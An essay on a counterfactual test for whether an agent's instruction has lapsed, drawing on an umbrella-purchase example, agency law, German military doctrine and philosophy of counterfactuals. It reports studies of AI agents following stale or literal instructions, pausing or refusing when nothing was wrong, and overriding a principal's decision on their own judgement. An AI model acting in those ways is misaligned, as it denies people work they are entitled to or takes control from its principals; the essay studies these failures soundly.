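# Would the Principal Have Given the Same Instruction? A Counterfactual Test for Whether an Agent's Orders Still Apply

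## What the test asks and when it is needed

The counterfactual-issuance test is a way of deciding whether an instruction still applies. An agent uses it when it is about to carry out an instruction, has learned something that the person who gave the instruction (the principal) did not know, and cannot reach that person in time. The agent asks whether the principal would have given the same instruction had they known the new facts. If so, the instruction still applies. If not, the agent has reason to think it no longer does, even though nobody has withdrawn it.

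A principal is a person or body that gives instructions, and an agent is the person or AI system that carries them out on the principal's behalf. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "principals" in much the same way, for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Lawyers use the words more narrowly. *Agents Aren't Agents* explains that a legal agent has to consent to act for the principal, which an AI system cannot do because it cannot form agreements. The test does not depend on the legal definition. An employee, a broker and a piece of purchasing software can each receive an order and then learn something that casts doubt on it.

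A new fact is anything the agent knows that the principal did not know when giving the instruction, even if it was already true then. Suppose a dispatcher sends a driver over a bridge without knowing that it closed an hour earlier. Once the driver learns of the closure, it is a new fact, just as it would be if the bridge had closed the next morning.

### How an instruction lapses

People give instructions based on what they believe at the time. Someone who asks a neighbour to water the garden every evening expects a dry week, probably without thinking about it. If it pours from Tuesday on, the watering is no longer needed, but the wording of the request hasn't changed, and the only person entitled to withdraw it is in another town and doesn't know about the rain. A lapsed instruction is one that no longer applies although nobody has withdrawn it.

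Drafting instructions more carefully helps only partly. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes legal commentary that a principal may think it impossible to specify every contingency in advance, and that even an agent with detailed, clear instructions "must decide what to do at the time the agent takes action."

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the linguistic concept of presupposition, meaning what an utterance takes for granted, to AI agents. A user who asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva presupposes that there is only one such reservation. Other instructions are given for a reason that will stop applying. In a case from *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a user asks for reduced motion on a device for a video editing session, and the calendar shows that the session ends in two hours. The agents switched on a setting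 that affects the whole device and didn't schedule anything to switch it off. Across ten models, agents made no plan to undo the change in 64% of such temporary requests, even though the user had said what the change was for.

### The umbrella order

Before leaving for ten days in a place without signal, a shop owner tells a purchasing agent to order 500 umbrellas on Friday at $8 each, for a total of $4,000. On Wednesday the agent learns that the town has cancelled its outdoor festival. The owner never said what the umbrellas were for.

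Most of the difficulty comes from that last sentence. The owner may have meant to sell the umbrellas to festival crowds, stock up for a wet autumn, or supply a local hotel that had asked for them. The agent would hardly need a test if the owner had said "for the festival stall", and could ignore the festival news if the owner had said "for the hotel".

There is also nothing wrong with the order itself. *AgentAbstain* (2026) lists situations in which an AI agent should hold back, including ambiguous instructions, self-contradictory instructions, and irreversible actions with serious consequences. The umbrella order is neither ambiguous nor contradictory, and $4,000 may be an unremarkable sum for a shop that buys by the hundred. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, also listed reasons for a model to set an instruction aside. Under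 that version, which was replaced in October 2026, a model could do so if the instruction conflicted with a higher-ranking one, if a later message superseded it, or if the model suspected a mistake. Mistakes here meant slips such as a forgotten "not". The owner made no slip and sent no later message, and the list had no separate entry for a change in the facts.

### Three simple policies

An agent could follow the instruction literally and place the order on Friday. One advantage is that an owner can plan around an agent that is known to do exactly as told. But if the umbrellas were for the festival, the owner will come home to $4,000 of stock for a crowd that the agent had known since Wednesday would not come.

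AI agents have often followed outdated instructions, sometimes because they did not notice that anything had changed. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) looks at coding agents that work from a file of standing project notes in which one line is out of date. In two of the three cases, the agents followed the stale line, and only 2 of the 133 runs that took the outdated path cited the file first. In the third, the agents found the right file on their own within two steps and never turned to the outdated location.

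Zhao and colleagues' study is closer to the umbrella case because its agents could see a sign that something was wrong. Their search returned one matching reservation but a count of two. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 still went ahead in more than half of their runs, but only 6 did when the search listed both reservations. The newest Claude and GPT models, which the researchers ran in October 2026, opened the second record every time and never went ahead. So agents are becoming less likely to follow a request literally when a record openly contradicts it. But no record contradicts the umbrella order, and the festival news matters only if the festival was the reason for the order.

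Or the agent could do whatever seems best for the shop. It might decide that 500 umbrellas is too many without a festival and buy 150, or none, or sun hats instead. If the owner had promised the umbrellas to the hotel, the agent has broken that promise without knowing about it. Even if the agent has excellent commercial sense, it has taken over a decision that the owner had kept. OpenAI's 2025 document required an assistant to stay within the scope it had agreed with the user, even when stepping outside it seemed to be in the user's best interest.

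User complaints partly support this. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts user reports of delegation gone wrong and counts 863 (13.0%) of agents violating an explicit instruction, 763 (11.5%) of agents departing from the expected course, and 35 (0.5%) of agents failing to adapt when circumstances changed. These counts suggest that people notice and resent it when an agent departs from what they asked for or expected. The last count may understate how much lapsed instructions matter, because an agent that keeps following an order that has lost its purpose looks obedient, and the user may blame the outcome on bad luck or on the order.

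The remaining option is to always wait for the owner, but the umbrellas must be ordered by Friday. If the agent is still waiting when Friday ends, a hotel that needs them is no better off than if the agent had cancelled. Some news also follows nearly every instruction, so an agent that always waited would get very little done. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it called confirmation of every step impractical.

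Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, make the best case for pausing. They argue that the usual ways of scoring AI agents reward them for going ahead when they lack the evidence or authority to do so, an incentive they call compliance bias. They propose that the agent pause, name what is missing, and then ask for it, run one limited check, or hand the matter over to a person. They report that software enforcing such pauses blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions, with usability of 75–92% in scenarios where the agent did have authority to act. The lost usability is worth accepting when a wrong action would do serious harm, but they acknowledge that refusing legitimate requests is also a failure. Zhao and colleagues found the same drawback when they added one line to the prompt limiting agents to what the user's words authorised. The line cut action on the doubtful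 reservation from 54% of runs to 9%, but it also made agents hold back more often when only one reservation existed and nothing was wrong. In the umbrella case, asking also works only if the owner can answer.

### What the test adds

An agent that obeys or waits will do the same thing whatever the umbrellas were for. An agent that does what seems best will consider the festival news, but will weigh it against its own idea of good stock-keeping. An agent applying the test instead considers what part the festival played in the owner's decision. If the owner was counting on festival crowds, the instruction has probably lapsed. If the owner would have placed the order anyway, the instruction stands, even if the agent thinks $8 is too much for an umbrella.

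The test also lets the agent dismiss most news quickly. By Friday the agent may have learned that the supplier has a new logo and that the café next door has changed hands. The owner would obviously have given the same order knowing either fact, so the agent can carry on without checking with anyone.

The test helps an agent apply the standard that Zhao and colleagues propose for AI agents. Under that standard, an agent may act only if every claim behind the act meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it holds, the user has settled it when asked, or the agent has told the user about it while the act can still be undone. The agent therefore needs a list of the claims that the act rests on. In the umbrella case, it does not know whether that list includes "the festival will take place." It can use the test to find out. If the owner would have ordered the umbrellas without a festival,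 the order does not rest on that claim.

Their experiments suggest how much harder this gets when the principal doesn't state the claim. In one set of tasks, a user asks an agent to delete a folder, or do something similar, and the tool shows that the folder contains one item. On average, 27 of the earlier agents went ahead in 28% of runs when the user had said the folder was empty, and in 67% when the user had said nothing about it. Some of the runs in that 67% may not be errors, because a user who says only "delete the folder" may know there is a file in it. The umbrella order is like these unstated cases. The owner didn't mention a festival, and could have been relying on it or could have forgotten it was on.

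### A counterfactual about a choice

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if the driver had braked a second earlier, the car would have stopped before hitting the wall. Such claims can be hard to settle, but it is clear what evidence would settle them. Investigators could use physics to calculate where the car would have stopped from its speed and the state of the road, and if necessary test the result with another car and another wall.

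The counterfactual in the test is about a person's choice. If the owner had known that the festival was off, the owner would not have ordered the umbrellas. The link between the news and the choice is the owner's reasons, which include what the owner wanted, what else the owner believed, and how much the festival mattered compared with other considerations. Two owners of identical shops could hear the same news and choose differently without either making a mistake.

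It is easy to slide from this question to one about events. "Would 500 umbrellas have sold if the festival had gone ahead?" is a question about customers and weather. An agent with good sales figures might answer it very well and still have no idea whether the owner would have placed the order. The test also changes only one thing in imagination, which is what the owner knew. The owner in the supposition is no shrewder or more cautious than the real one, and has not been talked round by the agent. (Which facts to add, as of which moment, and what counts as "the same" instruction all need more care than the one-sentence version gives them.)

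### Who proposes it

A search of writing on AI agents found no standard statement of the test, and "counterfactual-issuance test" is a descriptive label with no single author. Agency law has long applied a similar test to human agents. The closest wording from AI developers is in the guidance that two companies have written for their own models.

OpenAI's newer Model Spec includes something close to the test. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* dates the Spec to 29 October 2026 and reports that its foundation is faithfulness to what people intend and value, rather than simply following instructions literally. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the relevant passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. According to the passage, a model goes wrong if it follows instructions only literally, or if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".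 Instead, the model should consider "how the user might respond to relevant information", which means imagining that the user knows the missing fact. The model can point out that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made.

Under Anthropic's guidance, when a business that deploys Claude (an "operator") has failed to anticipate a situation, Claude should consider what the operator "would most plausibly want". In the guidance's example, an operator tells Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user then writes in French. Claude has to work out whether the operator cared about formality and never thought of French speakers, or wanted English no matter what. This closely resembles the umbrella problem, with French in place of the festival. However, Claude is told to consider what the operator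 wants, not whether the operator would have given the same instruction, and those two questions can have different answers.

Another line in Anthropic's guidance poses a problem for the test. Claude should work from its best guess about what its principals currently want "rather than conclusions they haven't yet reached", and should check in if uncertain. The shop owner hasn't heard that the festival was cancelled, so has reached no conclusion about it. On a strict reading, the owner's current wish is still for 500 umbrellas on Friday. The line is probably meant to stop an AI system from acting on values it expects people to adopt one day, and predicting an owner's reaction to one piece of local news takes much less speculation. Still, both companies are more willing to let a model predict a person's reaction than to let it act on the prediction, and both tell the model to check with the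 person, which the umbrella agent cannot do before Friday.

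## The same question in law and military command

Long before software had to, people acted on orders from principals they could not reach. A merchant's agent overseas might wait months for a reply, and an officer in battle might have minutes to decide. Lawyers and armies worked out rules for these situations, some of which come very close to the counterfactual-issuance test.

### Agency law

American lawyers often look up the law of agency in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Judges, professors and practising lawyers draft each Restatement to summarise the rules that courts have developed. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it.

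Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, "at the time of taking action", that the principal wishes it, and if that belief fits what the principal has said or otherwise conveyed. An earlier order is therefore not enough, and the umbrella agent has to reconsider it on Friday, when it is about to spend the money.

Section 3.06 lists the events that can end authority. Most are easy to notice: the principal dies or loses legal capacity, the principal revokes the order, or the agent gives notice of quitting. Under section 3.09, authority also ends, without a message from anyone, when circumstances arise from which "the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent" to the action.

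In the terms used here, the instruction has lapsed. The agent applies the rule alone, though a court may later decide whether the agent applied it well. Because of the word "should", an agent can't keep its authority by failing to notice the obvious. But authority doesn't end merely because the principal would have changed course. Suppose the shop owner wanted the umbrellas only for the festival but gave no hint of it, and nothing about the shop would have told a sensible agent. The agent still has authority on Friday, and the owner has to accept the stock. The agent's authority depends on what the agent had reason to think the principal would say, even if the principal would have said something else. Similarly, a principal's death ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it.

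A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a principal who wants an agent to buy silver, which then doubles in price overnight. The agent may reasonably infer that it should stop buying. (That inference would be safer if the principal were an investor than if the principal were a jeweller with a wedding order to fill.) According to the textbook, the outbreak of war also ends the agency if the agent can reasonably conclude that the principal, "knowing of the war", would want the agent to stop.

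The words "knowing of the war" make explicit what section 3.09 only implies, that the agent should imagine the principal knowing the news. A shop owner who hasn't heard about the festival hasn't stopped assenting to anything, so the agent has to imagine the owner hearing about it to conclude that the owner "no longer would assent".

The textbook also differs from section 3.09 in allowing authority to be suspended rather than ended. Suppose the town reinstates the festival on Thursday. If the agent's authority was only suspended, the agent can place the order on Friday as planned. If it had ended for good, the agent would seem to need a new instruction, which the owner cannot give. Suspension is the more sensible result here, and section 2.01 offers a way to reach it, because by Friday the agent can again reasonably believe that the owner wants the umbrellas.

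### What follows when authority ends

Section 8.09 requires agents to act only within their actual authority and to comply with all lawful instructions. An agent can therefore breach a duty by continuing after its authority has ended or by stopping while its instructions still apply.

An outsider such as the supplier, however, can rely on apparent authority under sections 2.03 and 3.11. This authority exists when the principal's own words or conduct have led the outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. If the agent has bought for the shop for years and the supplier has no reason to doubt the order, the owner may have to pay for 500 umbrellas that the agent had no right to buy. The owner's complaint would then be against the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that computer science theory has not dealt with such third parties.

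Section 3.09 also gives the agent no new powers. If the order has lapsed, the agent can't buy 150 umbrellas or a crate of sun hats instead, unless it has some other good reason to believe the owner wants them.

Some powers are meant to last even if the person who granted them has a change of mind. A borrower may give a lender the power to sell certain property if the loan goes unpaid. Under sections 3.12 and 3.13, the borrower can't revoke this "power given as security" unless the two have agreed otherwise. It ends when, for example, the borrower repays the debt or using the power becomes illegal or impossible, but not because the borrower regrets granting it. The power exists for the lender's benefit, and it would be worthless if the borrower's regret could end it.

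### Why lawyers look at the moment of action

*Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) explains why an agent has to consider the principal's present wishes. DeMott served as the Restatement's Reporter, the scholar in charge of drafting it. On DeMott's account, an agent is an extension of the principal, whereas some others who act for people, such as trustees, are substitutes who use their own judgement about what is best for them. An agent should interpret instructions the way it reasonably understands the principal would want when the agent decides how to act. The principal can still send new instructions, so it would be odd for the agent to consider only what the principal wanted at the start.

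*Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), a case that DeMott discusses, shows how much weight courts put on the principal's control. Campaigners had sponsored a California ballot measure against same-sex marriage. When state officials declined to defend it in court, the campaigners tried to do so themselves, claiming to be the state's agents. The US Supreme Court majority rejected this claim, writing that the campaigners "answer to no one" and decided for themselves which arguments to make. A purchasing agent that did whatever seemed best for the shop would also be moving out of its principal's control.

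Lawyers already disregard uninformed consent when an agent has a conflict of interest. Suppose the umbrella wholesaler secretly belonged to the purchasing agent. Under section 8.06, the owner's consent to the deal would count only if the agent had disclosed all the material facts that it knew, or should have known, would affect the owner's judgement. DeMott contrasts this with an ordinary agreement, which can be binding even if one side withheld something important. An agent that uses the counterfactual-issuance test applies some of the stricter standard to everyday instructions, because it gives less weight to the owner's approval once it knows something that might have led the owner to refuse.

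### Applying these rules to AI agents

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, illustrate reasonable belief with an errand. At 3 p.m. a boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office about 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask questions. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl conclude that the assistant probably had authority to choose the expensive option, given the urgency and the lack of direction.

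Their example can be extended. If the assistant heard on the way out that the office would be closed the next day, the assistant would find it hard to keep believing that the boss wanted to spend $150 on a 9 a.m. delivery, even though the boss's words had not changed.

Desai and Riedl prefer to treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and to look to computer science for ways to satisfy it. They do not want courts to apply agency law directly to software, because they worry that companies would use the idea of an independent software agent to limit their own liability. They cite Air Canada, which argued that its software was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. If agency law is treated as a specification, a developer could adopt section 3.09 as a design requirement without first settling whether software can owe anyone a duty.

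Other scholars doubt that the law's usual methods will work for AI agents. Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying problems with these agents, such as their discretion and their access to information their principals lack, but warns that the conventional remedies may fail. According to *AI Agents are not ready*, the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience all presuppose an agent with judgement and a motive to protect itself. An AI agent that misapplies section 3.09 can't lose a job or a lawsuit over it, the way a human agent might.

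It is also not entirely clear whose assent an AI agent should imagine. *AI Agents are not ready* describes control over such an agent as spread across its model weights, system prompts, tools and safety filters, none of which the user can observe or change. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that "shadow principals" undermine the goals of agency law here, but would rather adapt the law's tools than abandon them. In the umbrella case, the agent should clearly imagine the shop owner's assent, though habits from its developer will shape how it does so.

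Most of these objections concern liability and control. They are good reasons not to expect a court to discipline an AI agent as it would a broker, but much weaker reasons against having the agent ask the broker's question, since a developer can train it to do that whether or not anyone can sue it.

### Statutes

Judges face an extreme version of the problem, since the legislators who passed a statute may all be dead, and a sitting legislature doesn't answer questions from the courtroom. Aristotle explained in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the problem is unavoidable because laws have to be general, and general wording will eventually handle some case badly. When that happens, he wrote, it is right to correct the omission by supplying what the legislator would have said if present, and would have put into the law if he had known of the case.

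Aristotle's judge goes a step further than the counterfactual-issuance test, because he also works out what the legislator would have said instead and decides the case accordingly. The law stays the same for everyone else.

In a 1983 article on statutory interpretation, the American judge Richard Posner called a modern version of the idea "imaginative reconstruction". A judge using this method tries to think like the legislators who enacted the statute and imagines how they would have wanted it applied to the case at hand. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried uses "interpretative intention" for a similar idea, the answer lawmakers would have given to a question they did not consider. Critics reply that such methods let interpreters read their own views into the law.

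In *Commonwealth v. Welosky* (1931), the highest court in Massachusetts applied the method to a statute that drew jurors from people qualified to vote. Women had won the vote in 1920, so the statute, read literally, now included them. The court nevertheless held that women could not serve, because the legislators who first chose those words could not have meant to include them. Pennsylvania's highest court had ruled that women could serve under a similar statute in *Commonwealth v. Maxwell* (1921). The Massachusetts judges may well have been right about what the earlier legislators would have said, but by 1931 that was a strange reason to keep women off juries.

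Posner later compared the judge to a platoon commander who finds an enemy pillbox in the way and radios for instructions. The reply begins with "Go", and then the radio goes dead. The commander doesn't know whether to attack the pillbox or go around it, but doing nothing just because the message was incomplete would be irresponsible. The only sensible course is to work out what the superior would have wanted.

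### Military orders

In Posner's example the order is incomplete. German military doctrine also covers an order that arrived complete and made sense at the time, but no longer fits because circumstances have changed. Sonnenberger (2013), in *Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, traces this doctrine from 1806, when Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt. Armies had become too large for one commander to direct from a hilltop. The Prussians gradually developed *Auftragstaktik*, in which a superior sets the mission and subordinates decide how to carry it out. In 1869 the Prussian general staff, under Helmuth von Moltke, issued instructions advising commanders to order no more than was absolutely necessary and not to plan beyond what they could foresee.

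Normally a subordinate may choose only the method. The subordinate may depart from the mission itself after a *grundlegende Lageänderung*, a fundamental change in the situation, which means that the preconditions of the mission no longer exist. Sonnenberger, a lieutenant colonel in the German army when he wrote the thesis, says the subordinate has to ask whether the commander would have given the same mission had he known how the situation would develop, which is almost word for word the counterfactual-issuance test.

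A "no" releases the subordinate only if the situation calls for rapid action and the subordinate cannot get the superior's decision or cannot wait for it. After departing from the mission, the subordinate must still serve the superior's intent, report the change as soon as possible, and take responsibility for it.

Section 3.09 of the Restatement applies whether or not the agent can reach the principal. In practice the difference may be small, since an agent who could have settled the matter with a phone call will find it hard to show that guessing was reasonable. The larger difference is that the umbrella agent stops when its authority ends. A company commander whose mission no longer makes sense can't simply stop in the middle of a battle, so German doctrine leaves the commander free to do something else that serves the same purpose.

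This works because German officers receive the purpose along with the task. A superior's intent describes how the operation should unfold and what it should achieve, and Sonnenberger reports that German orders tend to give each unit as few tasks as possible and one purpose. The shop owner gave the purchasing agent a quantity, a price and a day, but no purpose. An officer given an order like that would find the question about the fundamental change much harder to answer.

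How much the condition about reaching the superior matters also depends on the technology. Sonnenberger notes that modern command systems can link a single tank to a commander several levels up. While the link works, a subordinate rarely has an excuse for not asking. But an enemy may disrupt the network, an army may have to limit its own transmissions to avoid detection, and a single commander can be overwhelmed when most units are fighting at once.

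### When the superior would have said the same

Sonnenberger also describes initiative that goes beyond even the superior's intent. It applies when an opportunity arises that the superior never imagined, or when further losses in a fight would be out of all proportion to any gain. As before, the situation must be urgent and the subordinate must have lost contact with the superior. German doctrine does not spell out this kind of initiative, but Sonnenberger presents it as a logical extension of the fundamental change in the situation.

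A commander who departs from an order isn't always acting on a judgment about what his superior would have wanted, as the case of Lieutenant General Hans Graf von Sponeck shows. In December 1941 Hitler issued an order restricting withdrawals on the Eastern Front. Erich von Manstein, who commanded the army to which Sponeck's corps belonged, had decided against giving up the Kerch peninsula in Crimea. Sponeck withdrew his troops anyway. A court martial convicted him, and he was later killed. Sonnenberger argues that commanders who broke contact against Hitler's order were following the army's 1933 manual, which allowed this when it was the only way to avoid defeat.

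But it is hard to defend Sponeck with the counterfactual question. His superiors had considered withdrawal and ruled it out, so they would probably have given the same order even if they had known everything he knew. Sonnenberger finds another basis for such decisions in an officer's ethical duty to preserve soldiers' lives where possible. That duty may be an excellent reason to disobey an order, but it does not make the order lapse. German law makes a similar distinction by requiring soldiers to disobey any order that would be a crime to carry out, whatever the superior knew when giving it.

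### The American version

The US Army adapted *Auftragstaktik* under the name "mission command". Its 2012 manual called for "disciplined initiative" when orders no longer fitted the situation, or when unforeseen opportunities or threats arose. In Sonnenberger's comparison, American orders were more detailed and restrictive than German ones, and American doctrine was vaguer about when a subordinate could depart from them. American officers had to judge whether an order fitted the situation, but the manual did not tell them to consider what their superior would have ordered.

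An earlier American manual included a different counterfactual. It defined "exceptional information" as information that would have answered one of the commander's critical questions, if anyone had foreseen the need to ask it. Staff and subordinate commanders were to search for it. The 2012 manual no longer defined the term, and Sonnenberger notes that American doctrine did not link it to initiative. The idea is still useful for the umbrella agent, because the owner would surely have wanted to hear about the festival, even if the order was for the hotel and should go ahead.

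### Judging by results

Armies have rarely managed to judge departures from orders on their merits. Historical examples suggested that people could tell acceptable initiative from disobedience only afterwards, by whether it succeeded, so Sonnenberger looked for standards for distinguishing them beforehand. After reviewing nearly two centuries of cases, he concludes that the only enduring truth for a commander acting independently is that "success justifies all measures." He wonders how people would judge Heinz Guderian and Erwin Rommel today, who became famous for their rapid advances through France in 1940, if a French counterattack had cut their exposed supply lines.

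The record also favours initiative that succeeded. Sonnenberger says it remains unclear how many subordinates misread the situation or their superior's intent for each one whose initiative became a model. The Prussian army of Moltke's time avoided judging by results, but only by praising initiative regardless of the outcome. Its commanders could also count on neighbouring units to join an attack they had started. That is harder in a modern army, where air support may need 48 hours of planning.

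Even so, results are a poor guide to whether the order had lapsed. If the umbrella agent cancels the order and it then rains for a month, the shop will lose many sales. But the owner might also have cancelled on hearing about the festival, because nobody knew on Friday that it would rain.

### Ordinary judgement

People seem to use similar reasoning without legal or military training. In *When Rules Are Over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) studied when people think it is acceptable to break a rule. In their main scenario, a stranger offers someone money to damage a neighbour's property, and nobody has asked the neighbour. They varied the sum and the amount of damage. Participants were more willing to excuse the damage when the neighbour would plausibly have accepted the bargain. The researchers call this reasoning "virtual bargaining", which means working out what people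 would agree to if they could negotiate. They argue that neither strict rule-following nor a simple comparison of outcomes explains the participants' answers.

The finding supports the idea that most people think hypothetical agreement can excuse a breach. It is less direct evidence about instructions, because participants were considering the person the rule protects, who had not made the rule or given anyone an order.

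### What they would have said then, or would accept now

Some of these rules concern what the principal would have said when giving the instruction. Aristotle, Posner and Imwinkelried all imagine how the lawmaker, at the time of making the law, would have handled a case the lawmaker had not considered. A German officer does the same with the superior who gave the mission. But under agency law, the agent considers whether the principal would still agree at the moment of action. Levine and colleagues' participants likewise considered whether the neighbour would accept a bargain being offered at the time.

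| Rule | Who applies it | Question | Time in question | If the order no longer applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's correction of the law | Judge | What would the legislator have said, knowing of this case? | Then | The judge supplies what is missing |
| Imaginative reconstruction | Judge | How would the enacting legislators have wanted the statute applied here? | Then | The judge decides the case that way |
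| Fundamental change in the situation | Subordinate commander | Would the superior have given the same mission? | Then | The commander serves the intent, reports and takes responsibility |
| Section 3.09 of the Restatement | Agent | Would the principal still assent? | Now | The agent's authority ends |
| Virtual bargaining | Anyone tempted to break a rule | Would the person affected agree to this? | Now | People tend to excuse the breach |

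The American manual of 2012 doesn't clearly belong to either group, because an officer can decide that an order no longer fits the situation without thinking about the superior. The counterfactual-issuance test belongs with the rules about what the principal would have ordered at the time, so it is closer to the German officer's question than to section 3.09. The test and section 3.09 will often give the same answer, but they can differ when something other than the principal's knowledge has changed, such as the principal's tastes or plans.

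## Fixing the question: which facts, which moment, which instruction

Two careful agents who agree about everything the owner wants could still apply the one-sentence test to the same umbrella order and get opposite answers. The test leaves four points unsettled: what we suppose the owner learns, what else changes as a result, when she is choosing, and how different her order could be and still count as the same one.

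### Which facts the owner learns

Suppose that by Friday the agent knows that the festival is off and that forecasters now expect three weeks of rain, neither of which the owner knew. Suppose also that the supplier is about to go bankrupt and will never deliver, but nobody in town knows this. If the imagined owner learns only about the festival, she doesn't order. If she learns everything the agent knows, she may order after all, because people buy umbrellas when it rains. If she learns everything that is true, she won't order from this supplier.

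The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes the same pattern using a race. If the speaker were an Olympic athlete, the speaker would have won. If the speaker were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, the speaker would have lost. If, in addition, the other runners were snails, the speaker would have won after all. Each detail added to the "if" part can reverse the answer. So an agent that knows about both the festival news and the rain needs to work out how the owner would react to the two together.

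We should therefore imagine giving her more than the changed fact but less than every truth, because the agent can't pass on facts it doesn't have. The bankruptcy may explain why the owner later regrets the order, but it can't guide anyone on Friday. Philosophers face a similar choice in theories on which a person's reasons depend on what a better-informed version of that person would advise. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, doubts that such an adviser must be fully informed and suggests that relevant information may be enough.

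The imagined owner therefore knows everything the agent knows, as well as everything the real owner already knew. If she had promised the umbrellas to the hotel, the imagined owner still remembers the promise, even though the agent has never heard of it. The agent should also pass on its doubts, so if it has only heard a rumour from the café next door, it should present it to the imagined owner as a rumour.

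When the agent is an AI, the test needs one further limit on what the imagined owner is told. The AI may know far more about retailing than the owner does, and giving the imagined owner all of that knowledge would make her shrewder than the real one. The real owner placed the order knowing that she was no expert on the umbrella trade, but she didn't know that she was missing anything about the festival. So it seems reasonable to give the imagined owner the particular facts of the situation and leave out the agent's general expertise. The line between them isn't sharp, and a report that umbrella sales fell across the country this spring could count as either.

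### What else changes with her knowledge

If the owner had known that the festival was off, she might have stayed at home, since she may only have been going away to rest before the busiest weekend of her year. In that case she would have given the agent no orders at all, so the literal answer to "would she have given the same instruction?" is no, even if the umbrellas were for the hotel and she would have ordered them herself on Friday morning. The agent would be silly to cancel the order for this reason, but the one-sentence test doesn't rule it out.

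The best-known account of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, only partly helps. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. On this account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in all the closest worlds where A happens, meaning those most like the actual world. When we ask what would have happened if someone had dropped a glass, for example, we ignore worlds where magic has made the glass unbreakable. For the umbrella order, the agent would consider the worlds most like ours in which the owner knew, when she gave her instruction, that there would be no festival.

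But the town made its decision on Wednesday, after she had left, so for her to know in advance, something earlier would have to be different. If the council had met a week sooner, other stallholders would also have heard, and the supplier might have cut its prices. Philosophers use the term "backtracking" for reasoning from a supposed event to whatever must have led up to it. Here it would add changes to the supposition that have nothing to do with the owner's reasons.

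Lewis proposed a ranking in 1979 that mostly prevents backtracking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the closest worlds are those that:

1. avoid large breaches of natural law;
2. match the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible;
3. avoid even small breaches of natural law.

Rough similarity in other respects counts for little or nothing. In the umbrella case, history stays the same until just before the owner speaks to the agent, when she suddenly has the knowledge. The date of the council meeting and the supplier's prices stay as they actually were.

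Lewis's account does not guarantee that the owner would still take her trip. Lewis was responding to Kit Fine's objection that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war, even though a world where the button short-circuits would be much more like ours. Lewis's ranking gets this right by letting consequences follow from the supposed event. But if the owner unpacks her suitcase on hearing about the festival, that is also a consequence, so an agent could apply Lewis's account correctly and still conclude that she would have given no instruction.

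The test must therefore stipulate that the owner still goes away and still has to leave the buying to the agent. People make choices like this all the time. In an example from W. V. Quine, someone might say that if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults. The bomb seems right in a conversation about Caesar's brutality, and the catapults in one about his weapons. The agent is trying to determine whether the owner's reasons for buying umbrellas still hold after the news, so it should let the news affect those reasons and keep the rest of her situation the same.

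That includes her other commitments. Suppose that with enough warning she would have booked a stall at a fair in the next town and wanted 500 umbrellas for it. On a literal reading of the question, she would have given the same instruction. But she has no such stall, so she would have nowhere to sell the umbrellas. The agent has to work with the bookings, promises and debts she actually has.

Causal models offer a simple way to do this. A modeller writes down which facts depend on which, sets one of them by hand, removes the links from its causes, and recalculates whatever depends on it. Here the agent would set "the owner knows" and "the owner travels" to yes, without explaining how she found out. It would leave her bookings unchanged and recalculate only her instruction.

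The agent still has to decide which facts to keep unchanged, and philosophers have no general method for that. Nelson Goodman raised the problem in 1947 with the example of an unstruck match in a dark room. To conclude that the match would have lit if someone had struck it, we have to keep the fact that the room had oxygen but drop the fact that it stayed dark. Goodman couldn't find a way to specify which facts to keep without relying on other counterfactuals. An agent with a practical purpose is a little better off, since it can at least ask whether each fact bears on the owner's reasons for wanting the umbrellas.

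### Which moment

In the original story the agent pays for everything on Friday. Suppose instead that the agent pays the supplier a nonrefundable $3,500 on Monday and owes the last $500 on delivery on Friday. On Wednesday the town cancels the festival. Without the festival, the 500 umbrellas would resell for $1,000 in total.

Had the owner known this from the start, she would not have spent $4,000 on $1,000 worth of umbrellas, so under the test as first stated, the agent should stop. But by Friday $3,500 is gone whatever the agent does. If it stops, the shop loses all $3,500, whereas paying the last $500 gets the shop umbrellas worth $1,000 and reduces its loss to $3,000. The owner would surely want the agent to pay.

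Let C be the full cost, R the part the agent has yet to pay, and V what the finished purchase is worth. Considering only the money, the order is worth placing from scratch if V is greater than C, and worth finishing if V is greater than R. The original test gives the wrong answer whenever V lies between the two, as it does here (500 < 1,000 < 4,000). The money already spent is not itself a reason to carry on. If the umbrellas would fetch only $300, the agent should stop, even though the shop would then have spent $3,500 and got nothing for it.

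A better question is whether the owner would now order the remainder. The agent imagines her on Friday, with the deposit gone and the umbrellas in the supplier's van, and considers whether she would tell it to take the last step. Her aims stay as they were when she gave the instruction. (A change in what she values is a separate matter.)

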